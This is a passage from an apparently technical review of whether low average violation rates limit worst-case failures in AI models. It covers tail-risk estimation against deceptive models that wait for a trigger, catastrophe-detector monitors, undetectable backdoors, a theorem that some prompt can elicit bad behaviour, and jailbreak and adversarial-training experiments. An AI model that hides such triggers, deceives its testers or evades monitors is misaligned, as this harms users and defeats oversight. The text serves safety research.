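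### Estimating a trigger without finding it

Neither method helps when the samples contain no sign of a failure. Jones and colleagues' method requires prompts that come close to causing one, and importance sampling requires actual harmful answers to reweight. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (September 2024) sets out a research program that aims to estimate the risk without either.

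In the proposal, a powerful AI system suggests engineering projects, and a second program, the catastrophe detector, labels each suggestion as catastrophic or not. The task is to estimate the probability that the system ever triggers the detector. Suppose the detector is triggered only when a suggestion is extreme in 20 different respects at once, and examining the system's internals shows that each of these arises on 1% of inputs. If they are independent, the probability of all 20 together can be calculated as (1/100)^20, or 10^−40, without finding an input that produces a catastrophe.

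The estimate could be useful without being precise, because it would only have to distinguish a deceptive system from a well-meaning one. A well-meaning system would almost never produce a workable plan for a catastrophe by accident, because such plans are complicated. A deceptive system that waits for a real opportunity will occasionally mistake a test for one. The probability of that mistake might be far too small to show up in sampling, yet still far larger than the probability that a well-meaning system produces such a plan.

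A neural network computes in layers, each of which transforms the numbers from the layer before. The proposed estimator follows a distribution of possible inputs through these layers at once. It approximates the resulting distribution of numbers at each layer and estimates the probability of a catastrophe from the last one.

The Alignment Research Center itself considers this version fundamentally flawed and gives a small example. One layer of a network calculates the answer to a complicated yes-or-no question about the input. The next layer calculates it again and checks whether the two answers match, which they always do. But an estimator that goes layer by layer doesn't keep track of how the first answer was calculated, so it treats the two as independent coin flips and puts the chance of a match at 50%.

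Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested simpler versions of the idea on very small models, with one, two and four layers. They replaced the catastrophe with a single token and estimated how often a model would rank that token as the most likely to come next. The inputs were random sequences of one type, such as English words or pieces of computer code. They ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs per type to find tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

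Two of the methods use importance sampling. They search for prompts that make the rare token more likely and reweight those prompts, whereas Angell's group reweights answers to a fixed prompt. The other two methods, which the researchers call activation extrapolation, do not search for such prompts. The more successful one splits the model's final internal state on each run into two uncorrelated parts and assumes the parts are independent. It can then combine any first part with any second part, so 65,000 real runs yield about four billion artificial states. Some of these would produce the rare token even if no real run did.

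Importance sampling performed best, followed by the method of recombined states. The simplest kind of extrapolation did barely better than guessing the same number every time. The researchers also adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to tokens whose true probabilities they knew. A developer couldn't make this adjustment for catastrophes, because their true probabilities aren't known.

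The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary of the experiment, explains why the center still prefers extrapolation. Importance sampling works only if a search can find bad inputs, which rules out triggers like the one in Hilton's hash example. Yet the probability of a given hash is easy to estimate by treating hashes as random. The center also wants to train models to make the estimate smaller. With importance sampling, this means training on bad inputs that a search has already found, which developers do anyway. Extrapolation might reduce the probability of failures that nobody has found.

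The summary concedes that a developer worried about a single token could just block it. Real catastrophes would involve long stretches of text or a series of actions. The summary also mentions more advanced sampling methods that might have done better than those tested, so sampling's advantage may be larger than the experiment measured.

### Whether such estimates are possible

Computer scientists have good reason to think that no efficient method can accurately estimate these probabilities for every program. The Alignment Research Center accepts this and hopes for estimates that are good enough. It illustrates the idea with logic puzzles, each a list of conditions on true-or-false variables. A random assignment of values to the variables has a seven-in-eight chance of satisfying any one condition. For a puzzle with 100 conditions, a reasonable estimate of the share of assignments that satisfy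 all of them is (7/8)^100, or about one in 600,000. This estimate is correct on average for random puzzles, even though finding a solution to a particular puzzle may be extremely hard.

The estimate fails if somebody chose the puzzle because it has many solutions. Training selects a model in a similar way, so treating a trained model as a random one would give a very poor estimate. The center responds that the training process contained the information needed to make the selection. It hopes to start from the estimate for a random model and update it alongside training, until the estimator contains as much information about the model's behavior as the model does.

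A researcher who used to work at the center disputes this in *Low Probability Estimation*, a critique on the LessWrong forum. After a year there, the critic still couldn't explain what it would mean to know as much as the model or its training process. One clear interpretation is that a scheming model may have its own estimate of how likely a good opportunity is, which testers could try to extract. But extracting it is the older problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows, and following distributions through a network doesn't obviously help with that.

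The critic also doubts that the estimates could be right for real inputs. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when a prompt is extremely false, extremely unkind and extremely unnecessary, and each property appears in two of 10,000 test prompts. If the properties are independent, all three coincide in eight prompts per trillion. If they always occur together, the figure is two in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. The true rate depends on how people write, and the model's internals may contain no information about that. The center replies that an estimator doesn't need information that the model lacks. The critic finds this reasonable for a scheming model but of little use for ordinary misbehavior, since a model probably contains no information about how often users' prompts will trigger it.

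The critic's main doubt is whether the method can work at all. As an example of what it would need to do, the critic imagines giving ChatGPT ten random dictionary words and estimating the chance that it writes at least 100 words and ends with a threat to kill the user. A conversation could reach that ending in so many unlikely ways that the critic thinks a reliable estimate is clearly impossible. The critic considers Wu and Hilton's experiment a negative result for the center's own methods. The only other result the critic mentions is a theorem about a simplified setting, with little prospect of applying to real models. Hilton was still arguing for the program in 2025, in the talk where he imagines a model waiting for 2032.

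Even a perfect estimator would need a distribution that included the trigger. The critic cites Paul Christiano's example of an AI system that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of a particular 617-digit number. Nobody can factor the number today, but eventually somebody will. Any distribution that testers write down now will give the correct factors an astronomically small probability, so the estimated risk will be just as small, and training to reduce it will have no noticeable effect. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges this limit. It hopes that more advanced estimators could use what the AI system knows about its future inputs, but it has not worked out how.

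The critic is more optimistic about a modest version, in which a program searches for distributions where the estimated risk is high and developers train the model to lower it. The estimates wouldn't have to be accurate as long as reducing them made the model safer.

Another objection is that developers may not need an estimate if they can run the detector on everything the model proposes to do. The center assumes that this would cost too much, and that blocking an action could itself be disastrous in an emergency with no safe alternative. The assumption about cost is open to question. The center's default detector is a weaker, trusted AI system with extra time to study each action. If a check costs a hundredth as much as producing the action, checking everything adds 1% to the cost. If checks are expensive, a developer could reserve them for actions that might do serious harm. The detector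 would also work on real inputs as they arrive, so its designers don't need to predict the world of 2032 or factor a large number.

The case for estimating is strongest when the monitor is poor. A detector that catches one attempt in a trillion is useless for blocking them, but the center argues that developers could still train against that tiny chance of detection if they could estimate it. Both approaches fail if the model can find a harmful action that the detector has no chance of detecting. Since nobody has shown how to estimate probabilities this small in a large model, a trusted monitor is the more practical choice for now.

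### When the attacker adapts

Each of the three approaches needs an input distribution, and an attacker who learns from refusals keeps changing it. A program that writes attack prompts the same way every time fits the assumptions of Jones and colleagues. If its first 1,000 prompts all fail, a fitted line can forecast how it would do with 50,000. A person who notices that one prompt nearly worked and writes variations on it violates those assumptions, because each new prompt depends on the results of earlier ones.

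Rewording a request could raise the highest elicitation probability far more than drawing extra random prompts. In the invented example above, drawing ten times as many random prompts raises it from 0.1% to 3.2%. In the rewording experiment, 25 rewordings of one real request raised it from one in eight million to 28%. An attacker has to recognize the best wording, which Angell and colleagues did with access to the model's weights. Attackers have the same access to open-weight models, and the researchers note that estimates like theirs could guide a search for jailbreaks. Someone attacking a closed model would mostly see refusals and learn more slowly.

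Testers could try to include adaptation in the distribution they sample from. The Alignment Research Center suggests treating a red team as a process that generates inputs and estimating how likely that process is to find a catastrophic one, even if it usually fails. Each sample would then be an entire campaign by skilled people, so fitting a line to the ten highest of 100 results would require 100 campaigns. The forecast would also apply only to that team's methods. The center points out that real users may search with more resources than the red team had, and a bound that covered all of them would have to hold for every input.

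These forecasts are more useful as warnings than as reassurance. An attacker who adapts can also draw prompts from the same source, so a forecast for attackers who don't adapt is roughly the least an adaptive one could achieve with the same number of tries. If 100,000 unplanned prompts are forecast to probably include one that works, a developer has reason to delay the release without knowing anything about adaptive attackers. A forecast that they probably won't include one shows only that sending more prompts from the same source is unlikely to succeed.

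## What mathematics says about average error and chosen inputs

A low violation rate on a test limits how far some ways of selecting inputs can raise that rate. Calculating the limit requires knowing how much the inputs in use differ from the test inputs, but not how the model works. Such limits are useful for changes in traffic and modest searches, but not against someone who can choose a single input.

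### What a low rate implies

Suppose the prompts in use come from a distribution D′ instead of the test distribution D, and no prompt is more than K times as likely under D′ as under D. Every term in the violation rate then grows at most K-fold, so

Σ D′(x) · p(x) ≤ K · Σ D(x) · p(x).

Suppose a model breaks a rule on one test prompt in a million. A hospital chain then adopts it, and medical prompts become more common, but no prompt becomes more than 50 times as common as it was in the test. The new violation rate is at most 50 in a million. The developer can calculate this limit without knowing which prompts fail.

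A similar limit applies to a process that picks one of n random draws, whether the draws are prompts, answers or plans. It can pick a violation only if at least one draw is a violation, and the chance of that is at most n times p, where p is the violation rate. If p is one in a billion and the process compares a million draws, it picks a violation at most 0.1% of the time, even if it picks one whenever one is drawn. This is the first limit with K = n, because comparing n draws makes any item at most n times as likely to be the final choice. In the earlier example, a company keeps the best of 100 programs and each program has a one in 1,000 chance of tampering with the test, so the limit is 10%, while the true figure is 9.5%.

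The two limits also combine. Suppose someone sends n prompts and adapts each one to the earlier answers, but no prompt is ever more than K times as likely as in the test. The chance of at least one violation is then at most nKp. With 1,000 prompts, K = 100 and p equal to one in a billion, this bound is 0.01%.

Both limits become uninformative once an attacker can choose a single input. If a prompt makes up one in a billion of the test distribution, sending it deliberately makes it a billion times as likely. If the violation rate p is also one in a billion, the limit is 100%, and a model that always fails on that prompt and nowhere else reaches it. For a string with a probability of 10^−100, the developer would need a violation rate below 10^−102 to limit the attacker's chance of causing a violation to 1%, and no test could measure a rate that low. If the test distribution leaves out an input,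 as with genuine news from 2032 in Hilton's example, no finite K applies.

An attacker's number of tries is also a poor estimate of n, because n is the number of random draws. As in the rewording experiment, a few different wordings can achieve as much as millions of repetitions of one request.

### Rare errors close to ordinary images

These limits allow a single input to fail every time, but they don't show that such an input exists or where it is. Researchers have proved more about image classifiers, programs that name what is in a picture. A digital image is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The small photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test set, have 3,072 numbers each. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels it.

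Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start with an image that a classifier gets right. They add random noise to every number, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and count the share m of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. If m is below one half, the median distance d from a noisy copy to the nearest error satisfies

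d ≤ −s · Φ⁻¹(m).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so a share m of a bell curve lies more than −Φ⁻¹(m) standard deviations above the mean. The result holds for every classifier, however its errors are arranged.

This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Among all sets of errors that contain a share m of the noisy copies, a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, has the fewest noisy copies within any given distance of an error. The noise at right angles to that boundary follows an ordinary bell curve, so the boundary lies −s · Φ⁻¹(m) from the center.

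| Error rate in noise | Largest possible median distance to an error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33s |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72s |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.75s |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 6.00s |

Cutting the error rate 10,000-fold, from 1% to one in a million, only about doubles the distance to the nearest error. In 3,072 dimensions, the noise typically moves an image by about 55s, more than ten times the distance to the nearest error at the one-in-a-million rate. Random noise spreads this movement over thousands of directions that don't bring the image closer to the boundary, so an attacker who moves the image straight toward the boundary can cause an error with a much smaller change.

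The inequality applies to distances from the noisy copies. For distances from the original image, the same formula is exact only if the boundary is flat. Ford and colleagues tested neural networks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, and found that most of the distances were close to those a flat boundary would give. For a picture of a panda, noise with s = 0.08 made the classifier answer "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. A flat boundary would put the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. A search that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024, so an estimate based on one kind of error can greatly overstate the distance to other kinds.

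*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier experiment that replaced photographs with an artificial task the researchers could analyze completely. The data were points on two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. A neural network had to tell which sphere a point was on. It made no errors on 20 million random points, so by the rule of three its error rate was probably below one in 6.7 million. Yet a search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

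For this task, Gilmer and colleagues proved an upper limit on the average distance to an error. The limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of dimensions, and at an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions it is about 0.10. It applies only to models that make some errors. When the researchers trained a simpler network on an unlimited supply of new points, the network learned the task perfectly and had no adversarial examples.

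The researchers also started the simpler network at a solution with no errors and trained it further. Its average loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, kept falling, while its worst-case loss rose steeply. After 1,000 steps, a search could again find adversarial examples. The task is artificial, but it shows that improving the average can worsen the worst case even when a perfect solution is available.

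### Whether real images fit the theory

These results rely on concentration of measure, a property of spaces where any set with a non-negligible share of the probability lies close to almost every point. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, proved that any classifier with a non-negligible error rate on such a space is vulnerable to small changes to its inputs. Spheres and Gaussian noise have this property, but photographs might not.

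Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, tested this on real data. They looked for a region that contained at least a fixed share of the images but had as few other images nearby as possible, because a classifier that made all its errors inside that region would be hard to attack. They then compared the region with a leading classifier trained to resist attacks.

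| | Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Handwritten digits (MNIST) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's ordinary error rate | 12.7% | 1.2% |
| Classifier's error rate under attack | 53.0% | 10.7% |
| Share of images in the region found | 14.2% | 1.4% |
| Share in or near that region | 29.2% | 8.3% |

Concentration could account for most of the classifier's vulnerability on the digits, but little more than half on the photographs. The researchers concluded that recent impossibility results shouldn't end the search for more robust classifiers. However, they had found only a region of inputs, and they warned that training a classifier to confine its errors to that region might be much harder or even infeasible.

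*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) casts further doubt on the theory's assumptions but does not suggest that images are any safer. The researchers prepared the same pictures at several resolutions. As the resolution rose, each class of pictures occupied a rapidly shrinking fraction of the space of possible images, whereas the impossibility theorems assume that classes are spread out. When the researchers put their measurements into one such theorem, the lower limit on the chance of an adversarial example was below zero, so the theorem gave no information about that chance. The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers had too few pictures to estimate directly the volume each class occupied and had to add many altered copies.

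Attacks nevertheless became easier at higher resolutions. For one classifier without special defenses, the average squared change per pixel value needed for a 90% success rate fell tenfold as images grew from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. The researchers leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of neural networks. Adversarial examples are well established in image classifiers, but the theorems that derive them from a nonzero error rate don't fully explain them.

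### What carries over to text

Several steps in the argument about images have no equivalent for prompts. Text changes in whole tokens, so nobody can add a little Gaussian noise to a word. A photograph of a panda still shows a panda after a tiny change, but replacing "treat" with "cause" in a medical question can turn a harmless request into a harmful one, which changes the right answer. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) point out in *Mission Impossible* that every change to a prompt is perceptible. Researchers therefore can't limit an attacker to imperceptible changes the way they do with images.

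The 2018 theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues does have a version for inputs made of separate blocks, such as words. If an input has n blocks and each is drawn independently, changing a number of blocks on the order of √n is enough to reach an error. A standard inequality for independent draws makes this more precise. If the error rate is m, the average number of changes needed is at most

√(n · ln(1/m) / 2).

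For 10,000 independent words, the limit is 152 changes at an error rate of 1% and 263 at one in a million, so again a much lower error rate adds little distance. For a prompt of 20 words and an error rate of one in a million, the limit is almost 12 words, and an attacker who replaces that many has practically written a new prompt.

Real text doesn't satisfy the condition, because each word depends heavily on the words around it. Someone who wants a harmful answer also doesn't care whether the prompt resembles an ordinary one. The theorems about images therefore don't establish that a language model with a low violation rate has bad prompts close to its usual ones. They apply more directly to models that also accept pictures, because an attacker can make small changes to many pixel values at once.

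### A theorem about prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a result about language models directly. They give every sentence a score for some behavior, from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good. They then treat the model's probability distribution over texts as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved one P₊:

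P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

The model generates text as if one of two writers, P₊ or P₋, had been chosen at random before the text began and had written all of it. The weight α is the probability that the bad writer, P₋, was chosen. A prompt is then evidence about which writer was chosen. If the prompt is much more typical of P₋ than of P₊, the model's next sentence will come mostly from P₋, even if α is tiny.

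The theorem has three conditions. The weight α must be above zero. The average score of P₋ must be no higher than some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. And the two components must remain distinguishable, which means that each further sentence drawn from P₋ raises the logarithm of the odds in its favor by more than some amount β on average. If all three hold, then for any ε above zero there is a prompt that brings the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε. The prompt needs a length, in sentences, of at most

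(1/β) · (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4).

With α at one in a billion, β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the guaranteed prompt is about five sentences long. Reducing α to one in a billion billion lengthens it only to nine. This resembles the pattern for images, in that a huge reduction in the bad component's weight makes the prompt only moderately longer.

People often overstate this theorem. In the discussion below *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, one reader cited it as proof that some prompt can bring any behavior with a nonzero probability arbitrarily close to certainty, then retracted the claim after rereading the paper. The mistake is easy to make because the abstract refers to any behavior that the model has a finite probability of showing.

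The theorem guarantees only that some prompt makes the model's average score almost as low as γ. Suppose that after any prompt, 60% of the sentences from P₋ score −1 and the other 40% score +1. Then γ is −0.2, and the guaranteed prompt makes the model produce bad sentences about 60% of the time, not 100%.

The theorem also requires that some bad text make more bad text likely, so a nonzero probability of bad behavior isn't enough. Model A, from the invented example at the start, doesn't meet this condition. It has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on every prompt, and each failure is independent of the text before it, so no prompt raises the chance above 1 in 10,000.

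Wolf and colleagues offer evidence that real models are roughly like this. They couldn't extract a bad component from a trained model, so they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat, an open-weight model from Meta, to show the bad side of agreeableness, a personality trait. Using the copy in place of P₋, they found that the original model's behavior turned bad after a few sentences, about as fast as the theory predicted. Across their experiments, log(1/α) was between 18 and 30, which puts α between about one in 65 million and one in ten trillion. These estimates depend on how closely the copy resembles a real component, and results for a personality trait may not hold for something as different as instructions for a weapon.

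The paper also covers some common defenses. If a developer samples n answers and keeps the best-behaved one, the prompt guaranteed to work grows by (log n)/β sentences, which is only 1.4 sentences for n = 1,000 and β = 5. Under some further assumptions, standing instructions to behave well lengthen that prompt in proportion to their own length. In a conversation, the attacker needs more text in total because the model's earlier refusals also work against the attack.

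Training a model to refuse may lower α but raise β. In these experiments, β was about five times as large in the chat model as in the version without safety training. Suppose training lowers α from one in 1,000 to one in a billion but raises β from 4 to 20. With ε = 0.1, the guaranteed length falls from 2.6 sentences to 1.2, although the bad component has become a million times rarer. Wolf and colleagues present this effect of training as a conjecture, and their evidence comes from one family of models and two behaviors.

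The existence of a bad prompt doesn't show that anyone can find it. Another reader in the same discussion observed that a password-protected computer system also has an input that defeats it, the password, and that its security depends on how hard the password is to find. Wolf and colleagues' own experiments suggest that finding a bad prompt can be easy for someone with a good substitute for the bad component. Limiting prompt length could also help in principle, but the guaranteed lengths are far shorter than the documents people routinely give to language models.

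Su and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from different assumptions. They divide a prompt into a concept, which determines what information it asks for, and a query, which determines how it asks. Assuming the attacker can change only the query, they derive a lower limit on the probability that the attacker succeeds. They also assume that safety training leaves in place the harmful explanations the model learned earlier, so the model could still produce them with some probability. The result therefore doesn't apply to a model that never learned the material or has lost it.

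### Models built to hide a failure

Model B, from the invented example at the start, has a low violation rate, but a certain phrase makes it fail every time. Therefore, no theorem can guarantee a safe worst case from a low violation rate without further assumptions.

An inspector who could look inside Model B might still find the phrase. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest developer can hide a failure much better by using a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that makes a model behave differently when its input contains a secret signal. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a program that approves or rejects loans. The bank checks the program's accuracy on past applicants and finds nothing wrong. But the company can get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits in it,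 and could sell this service to applicants.

Their first construction can add a backdoor to any classifier. It uses digital signatures, which let the holder of a secret key mark a message in a way that others can check but not forge. An inspector who can query both the original and the altered classifier, but not look inside them, can't find in any feasible amount of time even one input on which they differ, so the two have practically the same average error rate. Even someone who has seen several inputs that trigger the backdoor can't produce a new one.

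Attack testing is no more informative here than random sampling. Without the key, a skilled team would practically always fail against the altered model, just as it would if the backdoor didn't exist. In the earlier formula for failed campaigns, q₁ equals q₀, so a failure leaves the odds unchanged.

In the second construction, even an inspector who has the complete model and its training data cannot detect the tampering. The dishonest developer follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two fairly simple types of model, not for the networks behind modern chatbots. Like the first construction, this one relies on standard assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice.

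Backdoors of this kind are an obstacle to certifying models after training. Suppose a training method always produced perfectly robust classifiers and someone could backdoor it this way. There would then be a second classifier that no efficient test could tell from a robust one, although every input to it had an adversarial example close by. A developer who controls the training can avoid part of this obstacle.

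Goldwasser and colleagues discuss several remedies. A customer could supply the random numbers used in training and require proof that the company followed the agreed method, but this doesn't work well if the company also provides the expertise to design the training. Training the delivered model a little further may not help, because the signature-based backdoor can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor if the customer knows roughly how large a change triggers it, but a dishonest company that knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that still works.

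These constructions require someone who intends to deceive, so they don't show that ordinary training produces hidden triggers. But they mean that inferring a safe worst case from a low average requires some further fact, such as who trained the model and how.

### When a backdoor can be caught in use

A defender who can't find a backdoor in advance might still recognize the trigger when it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models this as a game with functions that answer yes or no. The attacker chooses an input distribution and an original function, then receives a trigger drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker must then produce an altered function that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on all but a share ε of inputs.

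The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, each with a 50% chance. The defender can examine the function and has to say which pair it received.

The game needs the trigger to be random. If the attacker could pick the trigger before choosing the original function, they could start with a function that already gave an unusual answer there and alter it by removing that answer. The two pairs could then look identical, and the defender could only guess. The game therefore doesn't cover a misaligned model that waits for a date or an opportunity, because that trigger isn't drawn at random from the test distribution.

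For a defender with unlimited computing power, the outcome depends almost entirely on ε and on the VC dimension of the class of functions the attacker may use. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible pattern of yes and no answers. It measures how flexible the class is. The defender's best chance of winning is, up to a constant factor in the last term,

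1 − VC dimension × ε,

or 50% if that is higher. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of one in ten million, the chance of losing is on the order of one in 10,000. With an ε of one in 1,000, the defender may do no better than a coin toss.

The defender wins by using the function's answers on random inputs to predict its answer on the input in question. If the function has a backdoor, a small random sample will probably miss the few inputs where it differs from the original, so the prediction will match the original's answer and disagree with the altered one. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote.

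In this game, a low average difference helps the defender, because rarer altered answers contaminate the samples less. The VC dimension of a large neural network is typically at least comparable to its number of weights, so the defender of a network with a billion weights would need an ε far below one in a billion. A trigger that appears once in 10^100 inputs easily meets that requirement. The remaining obstacle is that learning to predict such a network from its answers alone could take an impossible amount of computation.

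Christiano and colleagues therefore also consider defenders who have to finish in a reasonable time. If an efficient method can learn a class of functions from examples, an efficient defense exists too. Some classes are easier to defend than to learn. One example is decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions. When inputs are drawn uniformly at random, the defense takes no longer than evaluating one tree. But under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defense exists for the class of all programs of moderate size, because an attacker can obfuscate such a program by rewriting it so that it still works but nobody can tell how.

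Christiano and colleagues describe parallel work in which Goldwasser and others try to neutralize backdoors without detecting them. The defender corrects the answer instead of flagging the input. This work provides efficient methods for functions that are almost linear or almost polynomial, which are much simpler than a language model.

The negative result concerns the hardest programs in the class, and an attacker has to choose one of them. Ordinary training might produce only networks that, like decision trees, are much easier to defend. A developer would have to establish that from how training works, because networks that are easy to defend can have the same violation rate as networks that are hard to defend.

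## Experiments with chosen and unfamiliar inputs

Mathematics alone does not settle whether the models developers train become harder to attack as their violation rates fall. To find out, researchers can compare two models, or one model before and after extra training, on two tests. The first measures the violation rate on harmful requests that make no attempt to trick the model. The second measures the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a violation within a fixed budget. If the two rates usually fall together, developers can use the first test as a warning that a model is vulnerable to attacks.

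Some agreement between the violation rate on plain requests and the attack success rate is automatic. If a model answers 40% of plain harmful requests, an attacker who can also ask plainly will succeed at least 40% of the time. To remove this overlap, some researchers subtract the plain rate from the attack success rate, and others attack only the requests that the model first refused.

### Similar refusals, different resistance

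*Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025) compared open-weight models that had learned to refuse in different ways. Some were preference-trained, meaning they had learned from pairs of answers in which a person or a program marked the better one. Others were fine-tuned only on examples of good answers, including refusals.

On plain harmful requests from several benchmarks, three of the fine-tuned models looked almost as safe as the preference-trained ones. One of the three, DistilLlama2-7B, gave fewer harmful answers on average than the preference-trained Starling-7B-β.

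The researchers then used each model's weights to search automatically for text that would turn its refusals of 25 harmful requests into harmful answers. They repeated the search three times per model and subtracted the plain rate from the result. After 100 steps, the search had raised the share of harmful answers by at least 40 percentage points in the fine-tuned models, but had not raised it in Starling-7B-β or Llama2-7B-Chat, another preference-trained model. Searches of up to 24 hours against the larger Llama2-13B-Chat raised the share by an average of 4 points, and two of the three had no effect.

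The researchers made DistilLlama2-7B by fine-tuning a base model on answers from Llama2-7B-Chat, which was robust. The copy refused plain requests about as well as the preference-trained models did, but the search began to succeed against it within the first few steps, so imitating Llama2-7B-Chat's ordinary behavior hadn't made it robust. The text that the search found also worked on requests that weren't used in the search, including requests for hate speech.

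The study doesn't establish that preference training causes the resistance. In the one controlled comparison, the researchers trained a small model both ways on the same data, and both versions gave way equally fast. They suspect the model was too small or the data too limited for preference training to work properly. Developers had also put several of the resistant models through extensive testing by human attackers, which may have contributed to their resistance. Whatever the cause, a developer who looked only at plain refusals couldn't have predicted which models would give way within 100 steps.

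### When safety training helps against only some attacks

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) tested three attacks on models at different stages of training. One attack searches using the model's weights, another has a second language model rewrite the request after each refusal, and the third uses ready-made templates. Each attack had up to ten queries for each of 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, and the researchers repeated every experiment ten times.

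| Attack success within ten queries | Search using weights | Rewriting by a second model | Ready-made templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| Tulu 3 base model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tulu 3 after fine-tuning on examples | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Tulu 3 after preference training | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Tulu 3 after final training stage | 54% | 79% | 90% |

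Extra safety training made Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, more resistant to rewriting but much less resistant to the search. The researchers attribute this to the training material, which consisted of attack prompts in ordinary language, whereas the search finds strings that no person would write. The attack success rate fell by 23 points with rewriting and rose by 31 with the search, so a developer who tested with only one method would get a misleading result. An attacker can use whichever method works best, so the highest rate in each row matters most. That rate fell only from 98% to 83%.

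One attack's success rate rose while the other two fell, so no single average could have tracked all three. The main results don't include a violation rate on plain requests, so we can't tell how closely that rate would have tracked these changes.

The researchers also measured how much computation the template attack needed to succeed on half of the requests. In the safety-trained model, this varied about fivefold between kinds of harm. Harassment required the most computation and cybercrime the least. For cybercrime and other illegal activities, an attacker got more successes per unit of computation from the safety-trained model than from the original. A third category also became easier to exploit, but the paper lists it as chemical and biological weapons in the text and as misinformation in a caption.

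Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that uneven training data are the cause. They cite evidence that safety training data cover some kinds of harm more than three times as much as others. An average over all harmful requests would not reveal this problem if the well-covered kinds improved enough.

Tulu 3 is an open family of models whose developers released a version from each training stage. The models were most resistant to attack after fine-tuning on examples and became less resistant after preference training. The experiments of Meade and colleagues could have suggested the opposite, that preference training makes models robust. The content of the training data probably matters more than the type of training. Tulu 3's developers had reported that safety declined in the later stages, so in this case an ordinary safety score would have given some warning.

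### Training on successful attacks

Developers can also train a model on the inputs that make it fail, which is called adversarial training. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) describes an early experiment with this method at Redwood Research. A language model wrote continuations of stories, and a classifier had to detect every continuation in which somebody came to harm. People, some of them using software tools, looked for injuries that the classifier missed. The researchers trained the classifier on these failures and then had people attack it again.

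After this training, people needed more time to find a failure with similar methods, and the classifier missed fewer injuries in collections of attack examples, though some failures remained. Its performance on ordinary stories did not get worse. Testing on ordinary stories alone would not have revealed the benefit, which appeared when people deliberately looked for failures.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues did this on a larger scale in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025). They turned language models of many sizes into classifiers for tasks such as recognizing spam and judging whether a film review is positive. They counted an attack as successful only if it made the classifier misclassify an example it had previously got right. On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below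 5%. Accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or improved slightly.

Classifiers trained against a strong attack also resisted a weaker one. When the researchers changed the strong attack slightly, larger models kept most of their resistance and smaller ones kept less. When they changed it more, no model resisted reliably. They ran this last test only once because it was expensive, so the exact figures are uncertain.

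Making a model larger is another way to improve its average performance, but it has no consistent effect on resistance to attack. In one family of models, ranging from 124 million to 6.7 billion weights, the smallest classified spam with 98% accuracy and the largest with 99%. Attacks on this task nevertheless became more successful as the models grew. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On a task comparing the lengths of words, size made no difference to the attack's success.

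Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the effect of size also depends on the attack. They compared Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion weights. The search using the model's weights succeeded 99% of the time on the smaller model and 73% on the larger one. The template attack, which takes less computation, succeeded 99% of the time on the smaller model and 94% on the larger one.

When attacker and defender both doubled their computation, attacks became more successful at every model size Howe and colleagues tested. But the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and the researchers think it could eventually disappear. They extrapolated this from a spam filter, so it gives little indication of when a large chatbot might become safe.

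### Where the two improve together

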